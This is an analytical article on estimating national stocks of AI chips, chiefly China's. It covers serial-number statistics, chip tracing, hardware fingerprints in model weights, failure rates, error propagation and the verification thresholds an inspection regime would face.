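During the Second World War, Allied analysts estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured equipment. Estimating a total this way is now a standard exercise in statistics. Suppose a factory numbers its products from 1 to an unknown total N, and an analyst sees a random sample of k of them. N must be at least m, the highest number in the sample.

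To estimate how far N lies above m, the analyst looks at the gaps below it. Of the numbers from 1 to m, the analyst has not seen m − k. These fall into k gaps, one below each observed number, so the average gap is (m − k) ÷ k, or m/k − 1. In a random sample, the gap above m should be as long on average as the others. Adding it to m gives

**N ≈ m + m/k − 1**

Statistical Consultants Ltd gives an example with ten numbers drawn at random from 1 to 255. The highest was 232, so the estimate is 232 + 23.2 − 1, or about 254. In an example from Scientific American's *How math helped the Allies win World War II*, 15 numbers with a maximum of 242 give an estimate of 257, while the true total was 271. The typical error is roughly the true total divided by the number of serial numbers sampled. More exactly, it is about 23 in the first example and 17 in the second, so the first estimate was lucky to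 be so close.

Doubling the sample roughly halves the error in an estimate from serial numbers, whereas an opinion poll needs four times the sample to do the same. A random sample of 100 chips would typically give the total to within about 1 per cent, whether the factory had made ten thousand or ten million. By comparison, published estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four.

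Analysts at the American embassy in London used numbers from tyres, trucks, guns and rockets as well as tanks, according to *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026). German records later allowed a comparison:

| Tanks made per month | Estimate from markings | Conventional intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| Average, June 1940 to September 1942 | 246 | 1,400 | 245 |
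| February 1944 | 270 | – | 276 |

The long-run average was almost exact. The estimate for June 1940 was 39 per cent too high, but the conventional estimate was eight times the true figure. The estimate for February 1944 came from the road wheels of two tanks (Wikipedia, *German tank problem*, 2024). The analysts used the markings to estimate how many moulds the wheels had come from. They then asked British manufacturers how many wheels that many moulds could produce, because the markings alone could not give a production rate.

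### Why the method may fail for chips

The formula works only if serial numbers are issued in order. If a company assigns them at random or encrypts them, the highest one doesn't indicate how many chips were made. An analyst can test this by comparing serial numbers with date codes. If later chips consistently have higher numbers, the company is probably numbering them in sequence.

Unused serial numbers inflate the estimate of output. *The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement* (2022), drawing on Ruggles and Brodie's *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947), notes that German authorities gave manufacturers blocks of 100 numbers, which they did not fully use. If a chipmaker used only the first 60 numbers in every block, the formula would overstate output by two thirds. A large sample would reveal this, because the last two digits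 of the serial numbers would never exceed 60.

Numbering may also start somewhere other than 1. Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, extend the method to an unknown starting point by using s, the difference between the highest and lowest numbers seen:

**N ≈ s × (1 + 2 ÷ (k − 1)) − 1**

The lowest number in Scientific American's sample was 3, so s is 239 and the estimate is 272, which is closer to the true value of 271 than the previous estimate. The improvement was due to chance, since this method uses less information and has a larger error on average.

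A company with several product lines may number each separately, and the analyst then needs a sample from every line. Splitting the sample this way makes the estimate of the total less accurate. The typical error is 2 per cent with fifty chips from a single series, but about 4 per cent with ten chips from each of five equal series. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) covers a related problem.

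Biased samples are probably the hardest problem to fix. Chips that reach a laboratory through second-hand dealers may be older than average, so the highest serial number among them may be out of date. Chips from one server may also have neighbouring numbers. If eight such chips all have numbers just below 400,000, treating them as independent gives an estimate of 450,000. But they are closer to a single observation, for which the formula gives 800,000.

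Even a perfect sample of serial numbers would measure the manufacturer's output rather than a country's stock. If Nvidia numbered its chips in a single sequence, the highest number found in China would indicate how many Nvidia had made worldwide. The method suits Huawei better because most of its chips stay in China, but the total would still include chips that had since failed or been exported.

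### Tracing one chip

Investigators can use a serial number to trace a particular chip even if the numbers aren't sequential. Nvidia's management software, nvidia-smi, displays the serial number printed on the board's label and a separate GPU identifier that isn't on any label. The manufacturer's records can link the board to a server, an order and the first buyer. If the buyer declared that the server would stay in Malaysia and the board turns up in Shenzhen, investigators know which sale to examine.

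Manufacturers' service databases may show where servers went after they were sold. When an owner asks for a repair or a software update under warranty, the manufacturer learns who has the machine and often where it is. Owners of smuggled servers have good reason to use independent repairers, so an empty service history is not evidence that a chip stayed where it was sold. Repairers also move working parts between machines, so a server's serial number may no longer identify the chips inside it. These databases are private, and outside researchers usually need the manufacturer's help or a court case to see them.

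Printed labels are the weakest identifiers, as the alleged relabelling of dummy servers in the Super Micro case illustrates. Reading the serial numbers through software would have exposed the dummies because they could not run. But a dishonest operator can alter what the software displays, especially if the inspector is not in the room.

Cryptography offers a better check than a chip's label. During manufacture, Nvidia installs a unique secret key in each of its H100 and later data-centre chips. An inspector can send the chip a fresh random number to sign with its key, and Nvidia's certificate confirms that the signature came from a genuine chip. A counterfeit with a copied label would not have the key. However, the signature does not reveal the chip's location, and the operator must switch the chip on and cooperate.

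### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

Chips can also leave traces in the AI models built with them. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which Will DePue published on 12 November 2026, examined models that Chinese companies had released for anyone to download. The traces in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Exporting those chips to China requires an American licence, and none had been reported.

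A model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them from random-looking starting values, which software calculates from a number called the seed. A GPU divides this calculation among many parallel threads, and the number of threads determines where each value goes. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, compares the threads to people taking turns to fill a row of boxes. With 48 people, the first fills boxes 1, 49 and 97, but with 40, the first fills boxes 1, 41 and 81.

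For a large enough model, the number of threads is 2,048 times the number of processing units on the chip. The H100, H200 and H800 have 132 units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training overwrites most of the starting values, but some barely change, such as those for words that never appeared in the training data. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that best reproduced these nearly unchanged values.

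With that many attempts, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, so the layouts are very unlikely to be coincidence.

The layouts do not quite prove that the chips were Nvidia's. AMD's MI300X, which also falls under American export restrictions, can produce the same layouts if its owner enables only 148 or 152 of its units. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Unemployment Labs compared 377 values on which the two companies' chips give different results. The model matched Nvidia on 363 and AMD on none. The test could not settle whose chips were used for the other five models, but configuring a whole AMD cluster this way would be strange.

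What the companies did with the Blackwells is less certain. A developer could create the starting weights on one kind of chip and train the model on another. Unemployment Labs considers it a supported but unproven inference that the models were trained on Blackwells. The traces also don't show whether the chips were in China, and Chinese companies can rent Blackwells in other countries. The Decoder relayed a Reuters report in which a senior American official said that DeepSeek's Blackwells were believed to be in Inner Mongolia. The official did not explain how DeepSeek had obtained them. The chips belong in China's national stock only if the official was right about their location.

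Unemployment Labs also estimated how many Blackwells each training run would have needed, by dividing the required computation by the chips' speed and the run's likely length. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. DeepSeek could have used the same chips for both of its new models, so adding only each company's largest run is safer. The total is then about 5,600 to 7,750 Blackwells, or 14,000 to 19,000 H100e, though the plausible range is much wider.

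These chips amount to about 3 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025, so the finding is no reason to raise the estimate, even if smugglers supplied all of them. But the finding does make it harder to argue that leading Chinese developers had no access to Blackwells.

The absence of a trace is much weaker evidence than its presence. The newest models that Unemployment Labs could read from Alibaba, Tencent and several other Chinese companies matched the older Hopper generation, but these companies may use Blackwells for other work. The same official had expected DeepSeek to remove signs of American chips before releasing its model. Now that the method is public, a developer can avoid this trace by generating the starting weights on an ordinary processor.

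### From specimens to quantities

A random sample of chips could show what share came from each factory. If ten randomly chosen Huawei Ascends all contained TSMC dies, an analyst could say with 95 per cent confidence that SMIC had supplied no more than 26 per cent of production. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent would take 59 chips, all with TSMC dies. If Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in a year, the two limits would be 208,000 and 40,000 chips. The analyst would still need another source, such as shipment data, for the total, and chips bought from whatever dealers offer are not a random sample.

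Investigators could estimate the total number of chips from repeated sightings, even if the identifiers are random. Suppose they record the identifiers of 10,000 chips, and later record another 10,000 independently. If 100 chips appear on both lists, the second list includes 1 per cent of the first. This suggests that it also includes about 1 per cent of all chips, so the total is about a million. With 100 repeats, this estimate would typically be off by about 10 per cent.

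Inspectors can draw chips at random from a state's declaration, but investigators looking for undeclared chips have no list to sample from. They see the chips that people resell, repair or connect to outside networks. Undeclared chips that stay in a closed military data centre would appear in neither sample, so the estimate would omit them no matter how many identifiers the investigators collected.

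## Subtracting failed and retired chips

Sales, smuggling and production estimates all cover chips entering a country. To calculate the national stock, an estimator has to subtract the chips that have since stopped working. Owners don't publish those counts, so estimators usually rely on reported failure rates, most of which measure something other than how many chips have stopped working.

People use "failure" for four events. A fault may interrupt a job on a chip that works again after a restart. An owner may have a faulty chip repaired, or get a replacement under warranty. An owner may retire a working chip because it no longer earns enough to cover its electricity. Or a chip may be destroyed. Only destruction and unrepaired breakdowns reduce the computing power a state could use.

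### From interrupted jobs to dead chips

The best-known data come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, of which 148 came from faulty GPUs and 72 from their high-bandwidth memory. If each of those 220 faults had killed a chip, the annual loss would be

**220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9 per cent.**

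The paper also attributes 30.1 per cent of interruptions to faulty GPUs, which would be 126 rather than 148, but the causes add up to 419 only if the count is 148. David Bader, a professor of data science, gives the same 9 per cent in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), but he may have taken it from Meta's data, so it is weak confirmation.

9 per cent is almost certainly too high as a rate of permanent loss, because a restart or repair fixes many faults and one bad machine can cause several interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs in which corrupted data caused 37 interruptions, all of which engineers traced to seven machines.

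That job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Memory faults caused 22.9 per cent of them and faulty GPU computation 7.4 per cent. If each server held eight GPUs, the same calculation gives about 3 per cent a year, a third of the Llama 3 rate. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the fall in computation faults to fixing specific problems and quickly isolating malfunctioning GPUs. Isolating a bad chip stops it from interrupting the job again but doesn't repair it, so part of the fall may not reflect better chip survival.

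Newer chips have a shorter record. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 of Nvidia's B200s over 55 days and identifies 13 GPU hardware failures, equivalent to 17 per cent a year. The driver recorded an error code for ten of them, and the remedy Lablup lists for each code is a restart, reset or reboot. Lablup describes only one GPU replacement. That GPU had swapped out 254 faulty rows of memory before the server stopped recognising it, but the driver logged no error code for it during the 55 days. One replacement in 55 days is equivalent to 1.3 per cent a year, but with a single event the true rate could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 7 per cent.

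The gap between errors and lost chips is widest in a study of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, counted 63,253 errors on 848 A40 and A100 GPUs in 855 days, or about 75 per GPU. One GPU produced 99 per cent of the errors of the most common type. Serious memory faults affected perhaps ten GPUs, which the operators probably replaced.

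| Chips | Period | Faults or errors | Annual loss if each killed a chip | Known or likely replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 H100s (Llama 3) | 54 days | 220 | 9% | not reported |
| About 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | not stated | 205 | 3% | not reported |
| 504 B200s (Lablup) | 55 days | 13 | 17% | 1, or 1.3% a year |
| 848 A40s and A100s (Cui and colleagues) | 855 days | 63,253 | impossible | about 10, or 0.5% a year |

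The Delta figure is probably too low for a commercial AI cluster, because it leaves out GPUs replaced for reasons other than memory and Delta's A100s were busy only about half the time. IBM, by contrast, reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If all these failures were permanent, between a fifth and nearly half of the equipment would be lost within a year. A permanent loss of 1 to 3 per cent a year seems a fair guess for well-maintained Nvidia chips, with 9 per cent as a cautious upper figure.

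None of these studies covers Huawei's Ascend chips, so applying Nvidia's rates to them is a guess. Ascends make up about 700,000 of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts inside China, so each percentage point of error in the annual rate changes the count by about 7,000 H100e a year.

### Repairs and replacements

A warranty replacement leaves the stock unchanged, but whether to subtract the failed chip depends on how the chips were counted. A revenue-based estimate misses a replacement sent free of charge, so subtracting the failed chip makes the count one too low. An estimate based on wafers or memory includes both chips, so subtracting the failed one is correct.

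Smuggled chips have no warranty. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service clusters built from them, and says it is unclear how well other engineers could. Some engineers evidently can repair the chips, since BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, found about a dozen small companies offering repairs, mainly of H100s and A100s. The Decoder adds that one shop handles up to 500 chips a month and another up to 200, for about a tenth of the chip's original price. If a dozen shops each repaired 200 to 500 chips a month, together they could repair 29,000 to 72,000 a year.

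China has lawfully bought about 435,000 A100s, A800s and H800s, and Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling adds 466,000 chips. At 9 per cent a year, those 900,000 chips would develop about 81,000 faults. The repair shops may therefore be able to fix a large share of them, though both shops' figures are maximums and some chips will come back more than once. TechRadar lists fan replacement and circuit-board fixes among the repairs, which suggests the processor itself is often intact.

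The same shops are evidence of heavy wear. Industry sources told Reuters that many of the GPUs had run nonstop for years and now failed often. An American failure rate could be too low for these GPUs, even after accounting for repairs.

### Retirement and service life

Large cloud companies spread the cost of AI servers over five to six years in their accounts, according to *GPU Depreciation*, an anonymous online reference. Companies revise these periods to suit their plans or their view of the technology. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) reports that Amazon went from three years to four in January 2020, and IntuitionLabs cites an annual report that records a cut from six years to five from January 2025. IntuitionLabs also notes that the schedules cover servers and networking equipment and are not estimates of how long a GPU physically lasts.

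Investors dispute whether depreciating chips over five or six years is honest. The investor Michael Burry estimates that big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). The research firm Alpine Macro replied that new software also improves older chips such as the A100. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) is also sceptical of long lifespans, arguing that an H100 is worth almost nothing once its power and cooling cost more than its output earns, and that rental prices do not suggest strong demand for old chips.

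This dispute matters little for a national count. A government that wants a secret training run doesn't need the chips to make a profit, so a chip that Princeton CITP would value at zero still belongs in the stock. If its owner sells it abroad, it should be subtracted as an export, not as a loss.

AI chips appear to last longer than either side's estimate of their economic life. One expert quoted alongside Bader expects them to break down after five to ten years but to be worth running for only three to five. According to Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, and Google said that eight-year-old TPUs were still fully used, though both companies had reason to reassure investors. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* gives firmer evidence from Microsoft, which withdrew rental machines with three older Nvidia models seven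 to nine years after the chips' launch, and those with the V100 after about seven and a half. Many of those chips were younger than that, because companies keep buying a model for years after its launch. Ending a rental service also does not necessarily mean scrapping the chips.

### The survival formula

To turn a failure rate into a deduction, an estimator needs the age of the chips as well as their number:

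**Stock = the sum, over all years, of (chips acquired in that year × share surviving at their present age)**

The hazard is the rate at which chips still working at a given age fail. The simplest model assumes a constant hazard h, so the share of chips surviving to age a is exp(−h × a). If h is 0.09 a year, 91 per cent of chips survive one year and 64 per cent survive five. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) models GPU lifetimes with a hazard that can change with age and differ by cause of failure.

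The table applies this hazard to ChinaTalk's estimates for China at the end of 2025, excluding a small number of AMD chips. Ages are measured from the midpoint of each buying period, except for Chinese-made chips, which are assumed to be one year old on average.

| Chips | H100e acquired | Average age | Share surviving | H100e lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 62,000 | 4.2 years | 69% | 20,000 |
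| A800 and H800 | 155,000 | 2.7 years | 78% | 33,000 |
| H20 | 224,000 | 1.3 years | 89% | 25,000 |
| Smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | 1.5 years | 87% | 18,000 |
| Smuggled in 2025 | 312,000 | 0.5 years | 96% | 14,000 |
| Chinese-made | 904,000 | 1 year | 91% | 78,000 |
| Total | 1,797,000 | | 90% | 188,000 |

ChinaTalk doesn't subtract dead chips from its total, so at this loss rate the total would be about 10 per cent too high. At 3 per cent a year, the loss falls to about 66,000 H100e. Either correction is small compared with the uncertainty in ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate, whose interval is more than a million H100e wide.

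### Why a production halt changes the answer

When a stock is growing fast, most of its chips are too young to have failed. If intake multiplies by G every year, the share of all chips ever made that have died is

**h ÷ (h + ln G).**

That share is 7 per cent if h is 0.09 and G is 3.3, Epoch AI's first estimate of the growth in computing power sold. At the more recent growth of 2.5 times a year, it is 9 per cent. Retirement has a similarly small effect. Epoch AI assumes that a chip typically lasts three to six years, but even if owners scrapped every chip at three years old, they would remove less than 3 per cent of all chips at a growth rate of 3.3 times a year.

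Now suppose that an agreement stops production, so no new chips arrive and the existing ones keep ageing. After five years at the same hazard, 36 per cent (1 − exp(−0.45)) of the chips that were working when production stopped are gone.

| Annual hazard | Share already lost when intake grows 3.3 times a year | Further loss after a five-year halt | What remains of 3 million working H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
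| 1% | 0.8% | 5% | 2.85 million |
| 3% | 2.5% | 14% | 2.58 million |
| 9% | 7% | 36% | 1.91 million |

An estimator who can't tell whether the loss rate is 1 per cent or 9 per cent misstates the total by about 6 per cent during rapid growth, and by nearly a million H100e after the halt.

A constant failure rate may also be wrong for old chips. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, began operating in 2013 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs and at first had fewer failures than expected. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that failures began rising in the second half of 2015. At the peak, Titan was losing 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU, a rate equivalent to 23 per cent of its GPUs a year. The cause was a manufacturing fault on the card, not in the GPU chip, and heat made it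 worse.

Suppose chips were one year old when production halted and then failed in a pattern similar to Titan's, with an annual hazard of 3 per cent until they were two and a half years old and 23 per cent from then on. After five years, 57 per cent would be gone instead of 36. Titan's fault was specific to one product, so this is not a forecast for the H100. But no large fleet of H100s has yet reached the age of eight, so a similar rise in failures can't be ruled out.

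Titan also gives some idea of how maintenance works without new supply. Nvidia no longer made the part, and replacing every GPU was impossible. By July 2017 the laboratory had replaced 9,500, using units that had been found or specially manufactured. Under a halt, owners would have to rely on stored spares and parts from broken machines. They would also have good reasons to run chips cooler and less often, and to stop retiring old ones, since there would be nothing newer to buy. These responses would slow the losses, but existing data are not enough to predict by how much.

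### Proving that a chip is dead

If a state can reduce its declared stock by reporting failures, it can easily hide working chips by overstating how many failed. Suppose a state with 3 million H100e reports losing 9 per cent in a year, or 270,000, when it really lost 3 per cent, or 90,000. It then has 180,000 working H100e that are no longer in its declared stock, enough for two secret year-long training runs of 10²⁷ operations each. Failure statistics from other countries could not disprove the claim, because 9 per cent is within the range that operators have reported. This is a strong reason for the rule in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty that a broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction.

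Scrap records are the easiest evidence to collect but also the weakest, because the state or its companies write them. They are more useful if they list serial numbers that inspectors can match to purchase records and to an independent recycler's receipts. Even then, a receipt for a server doesn't prove that the server still contained its GPUs.

Chips returned to a foreign manufacturer are better evidence of failure, because someone outside the state's control can examine them. This would work for chips that Nvidia sold lawfully and still services. It wouldn't work for smuggled chips, which their owners can't send back, or for Huawei chips in Chinese data centres, which stay in the country when they are returned.

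Witnessed destruction is the strongest proof, provided that inspectors know what they are destroying. A dead chip cannot pass the cryptographic check that identifies a working one, so inspectors would have to rely on physical examination and on labels, which people can copy. X-raying or opening a random sample would expose cheap substitutes if there were many of them. If the state in the example handed over substitutes for the 180,000 chips it had kept, two thirds of the 270,000 "dead" chips would be fake, and a random sample of four would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. If only 1 per cent were fake, inspectors would need to examine about 300 chips for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

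A genuine chip that won't start may still be repairable, as the Shenzhen workshops show. Inspectors would therefore need to see the processor dies and the memory destroyed, not just the board around them. Otherwise a repairer could move working parts to another board after the chip was removed from the register.

Inspectors cannot witness chip losses that happened before the agreement. For China at the end of 2025, these losses could range from about 20,000 H100e at a hazard of 1 per cent to 188,000 at 9 per cent. Old repair invoices and warranty returns could support part of a claim, but many owners of smuggled chips will have kept no records or have reason not to show them.

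## Adding up the balance and its error

Once an estimator has a figure for each flow of chips, calculating the total is simple arithmetic. Estimating the total's error is harder, because the errors in the individual figures can't simply be added together. For China, most of the error comes from smuggling, although smuggled chips make up only about a quarter of the estimated stock.

### The balance for China

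With smuggled imports listed separately, the stock equation becomes

**Stock = opening stock + production + lawful imports + smuggled imports − exports − losses**

Each term has a standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so dividing its full width by 3.29 gives the standard error.

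The table applies this to chips inside China at the end of 2025, using ChinaTalk's estimates. The opening stock is zero because the count starts with the A100 in 2020, and the table also treats exports as zero. Losses are based on an assumed failure rate of 3 per cent a year, with bounds of 1 and 9 per cent. All figures are in thousands of H100e.

| Term | Estimate | 90% interval | Standard error | Share of squared error |
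|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460 | 395–570 | 53 | 2% |
| Smuggled imports | 452 | 194–1,345 | 350 | 79% |
| Chinese production | 904 | 560–1,100 | 164 | 17% |
| Losses | −66 | 20–188 | 51 | 2% |
| Stock | 1,750 | | 393 | 100% |

The last column uses squares because the squares of independent errors add up, so the largest error dominates. Knowing the amount of smuggling exactly would cut the standard error of the total from 393,000 to 180,000 H100e, while knowing Chinese production exactly would cut it only to 358,000.

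ChinaTalk's headline total of 2.8 million also includes 1,026,000 H100e rented abroad (600,000 to 1.8 million). Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. In ChinaTalk's figures, these two groups account for nearly nine tenths of the squared error in the combined total. Leaving out the rented chips lowers the standard error from 537,000 to 393,000 H100e, but the total shrinks proportionally more, so the relative error rises from 19 to 22 per cent.

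Errors in production estimates may soon be as large as errors in smuggling estimates. Feith, of the Hudson Institute think tank in Washington, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. If IFP compares chips by 8-bit speed, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median for the same year is 880,000. The gap between the top of IFP's range and Epoch AI's median would then be 480,000 H100e, which is larger than the standard error for all smuggling through 2025.

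### How the errors combine

ChinaTalk's interval for its headline total is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e. Adding the low ends of the intervals for its four terms gives 1.75 million, and adding the high ends gives 4.82 million, so ChinaTalk seems to have combined them this way. If the errors were independent, the chance of all four terms falling below their low ends would be 1 in 160,000, and the combined interval would cover much more than 90 per cent of the possibilities.

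Independent errors partly cancel, because an overestimate of one term often offsets an underestimate of another. Their combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares. ChinaTalk's intervals are lopsided, so a reasonable shortcut is to combine the distances below and above the estimates separately, in thousands of H100e:

**Below: √(65² + 258² + 344² + 122²) ≈ 452**

**Above: √(110² + 893² + 196² + 46²) ≈ 922**

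This shortcut gives an interval of about 1.3 to 2.7 million H100e for chips inside China, while adding the extremes gives 1.0 to 3.0 million. The same shortcut narrows ChinaTalk's headline interval to about 2.2 to 4.0 million.

Lopsided intervals also shift the central estimate, because medians, unlike averages, don't add up exactly. The smuggling estimate could be 893,000 too low but only 258,000 too high, so its average is well above its median of 452,000. If each side of the distribution is half a bell curve, the average is about 606,000. Making the same assumption for every term gives a median stock of about 1.8 million H100e, slightly above the 1.75 million in the table.

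Errors that several terms share don't cancel. If the conversion to H100e overrated every chip in China by 10 per cent, the three estimates of chips acquired would all be too high, by 182,000 H100e in total. If each estimate instead had its own independent 10 per cent error, the combined error would typically be 111,000 H100e. Terms that draw on the same source can also share errors. ChinaTalk took both its Nvidia sales and its Ascend figures from Epoch AI, so a mistake in Epoch AI's methods could distort the estimates of both lawful imports and Chinese production.

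The smuggling estimates for the two years also share a source of error. ChinaTalk's ranges are 17,500 to 780,000 chips for 2024 and 176,000 to 565,000 H100e for 2025, and its two-year interval is again the sum of the extremes. Treating the years as independent would narrow it to about 270,000 to 1.14 million. But both years' models rest on similar assumptions about Chinese dealers, so the wider interval may be more accurate.

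Some errors are linked in the opposite direction. Epoch AI warns that the uncertainties in estimates for different chip owners may be correlated, because the owners' shares all come out of one uncertain total. If an estimator assigns too many chips to one owner, the others get too few. The same problem applies to the 50,000 chips that Nvidia's auditors couldn't find at Megaspeed, which Chinese companies could be renting in Southeast Asia or using in China. Putting them in the wrong category wouldn't change ChinaTalk's headline total, but it would change the estimated stock on Chinese territory.

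### How many missing chips a count can reveal

The unaccounted-for quantity will rarely be exactly zero, even if a state is honest. Inspectors therefore need a threshold above which they treat it as suspicious.

Suppose they accept a 5 per cent chance of accusing an honest state. If the errors follow a bell curve, the threshold is 1.645 standard errors. A state that hides exactly that many chips has an even chance of escaping notice, because errors are as likely to push the difference below the threshold as above it. To be caught 95 per cent of the time, the state must hide another 1.645 standard errors' worth:

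**Smallest quantity reliably detected = (1.645 + 1.645) × standard error ≈ 3.3 × standard error**

This is also the full width of the 90% interval. The standard error here must include mistakes in the inspectors' own count. The table applies the rule to a stock of 3 million H100e. Its last column shows how many training runs of 10²⁷ operations the hidden chips could complete each year, if each run uses 80,000 H100s for a year.

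| Standard error | Alarm threshold | Smallest quantity reliably detected | Secret runs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (150,000) | 247,000 | 494,000 | 6 |
| 10% (300,000) | 494,000 | 987,000 | 12 |
| 30% (900,000) | 1,480,000 | 2,960,000 | 37 |

With a 30 per cent error, inspectors could count on detecting hidden chips only if a state hid almost its whole stock. To detect the 80,000 chips needed for a single run, which make up 2.7 per cent of the stock, they would need a standard error of about 24,000 chips, or 0.8 per cent.

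The standard error for chips inside China is 393,000 H100e, so the smallest hidden stock that inspectors could reliably detect is about 1.3 million, or three quarters of the estimated total. China could declare 1.3 million H100e and stay within the 90% interval. If it actually had 2.7 million, that declaration would hide more than half of them.

Inspectors could lower the threshold, but they would then accuse honest states more often. Repeating the estimate every year for ten years helps less than ten independent tests would, because if an analyst undercounted smuggling in 2024, those chips will be missing from each later total too.

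### Estimating the stock from demand

Comparing the balance with an independent estimate could reveal an error. ChinaTalk's demand estimate, by Nick Corvino, was 2.8 million H100e, almost the same as the supply total. ChinaTalk reports that the two analysts didn't share their numbers until both had finished. It later described the estimates as converging on roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million.

Corvino first estimated that chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses of finished models keep 237,000 H100e running continuously. He assumed that installed chips are busy 55 per cent of the time, which implies that these uses need 431,000 installed H100e.

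For training, he started with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. He raised this by half because he suspected under-reporting, then estimated the needs of twenty laboratories and of other work such as video models. The total was 298 million H100e-hours a year. A chip that trains models for four months a year at 80 per cent utilisation provides 2,336 hours, so the training would take about 128,000 H100e.

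The two parts come to about 558,000 H100e. Corvino divided this by 20 per cent, his estimate of the share of all China's chips operating at any moment:

**558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e**

His plausible range for that share is 10 to 30 per cent, which gives 5.6 million at the low end and 1.9 million at the high end. His estimate of the share comes from conversations and other people's estimates, not from measurements of Chinese data centres.

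The last step also appears to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 H100e already include chips that are idle between requests or training runs. About 271,000 H100e are operating at an average moment, made up of 237,000 running finished models and 34,000 for training if the training hours are spread over the year. Dividing 271,000 by 20 per cent gives only 1.4 million H100e.

The 20 per cent is unlikely to mean the share of chips assigned to any work at all. More than 2 million H100e would then be in transit, in reserve or otherwise unassigned, even though the country's companies smuggle chips and rent more abroad.

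Errors in the workload estimates also grow in the later steps, because dividing by 55 per cent and then by 20 per cent multiplies inference demand by about nine. Corvino assigned 45,000 H100e to government surveillance, military and industrial systems, the number he trusts least. That guess adds about 409,000 H100e to the final estimate, almost as much as ChinaTalk's smuggling term.

### The Chinese government's figure

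China publishes its national "intelligent computing capacity" in exaflops, or billions of billions of operations per second. The *Digital China Development Report 2025*, from the National Data Administration, puts it at 1.59 million petaflops, or 1,590 exaflops, at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). If this refers to 16-bit operations, dividing by the H100's 989 trillion a second gives

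**1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.61 million H100e.**

That is 8 per cent below the 1.75 million in the balance. The comparison leaves out rented chips, assuming that the official total covers only machines in China.

The industry ministry has since given a figure each quarter. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) quotes a vice minister's figure for the end of March. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) gives the June figure from a government press conference, and *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) gives September's. The June and September reports also give year-on-year growth rates of 177 and 146 per cent, which imply the totals for a year earlier.

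| End of | Official capacity (exaflops) | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 789 (implied) | 0.80 million |
| September 2025 | 1,054 (implied) | 1.07 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

The conversion depends on what kind of operations the officials counted. The June report specifies 16-bit arithmetic, as does CGTN (2026) for March, but the reports for December and September don't. If data-centre operators reported the higher "sparse" speeds, which assume that chips skip many zeros, the true total could be as little as half the official one.

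Another problem is that the national monitoring system covers only part of the stated total. 高 (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*, reported that the system could observe 857,000 petaflops in December 2025, or 54 per cent. By March it was connected to 1.37 million petaflops, or 73 per cent. Figures for the rest must come from another source, such as reports by companies or local governments.

The series also grew surprisingly fast in late 2025. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025) gives 780,000 petaflops for that August, close to the implied total for June. The series then rose by about 540,000 H100e in the last three months of the year, roughly as much as Epoch AI thinks Huawei produced in all of 2025. Companies may have been installing chips they had bought earlier. But the December figure and the implied September figure come from different agencies,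 which may also have counted different things.

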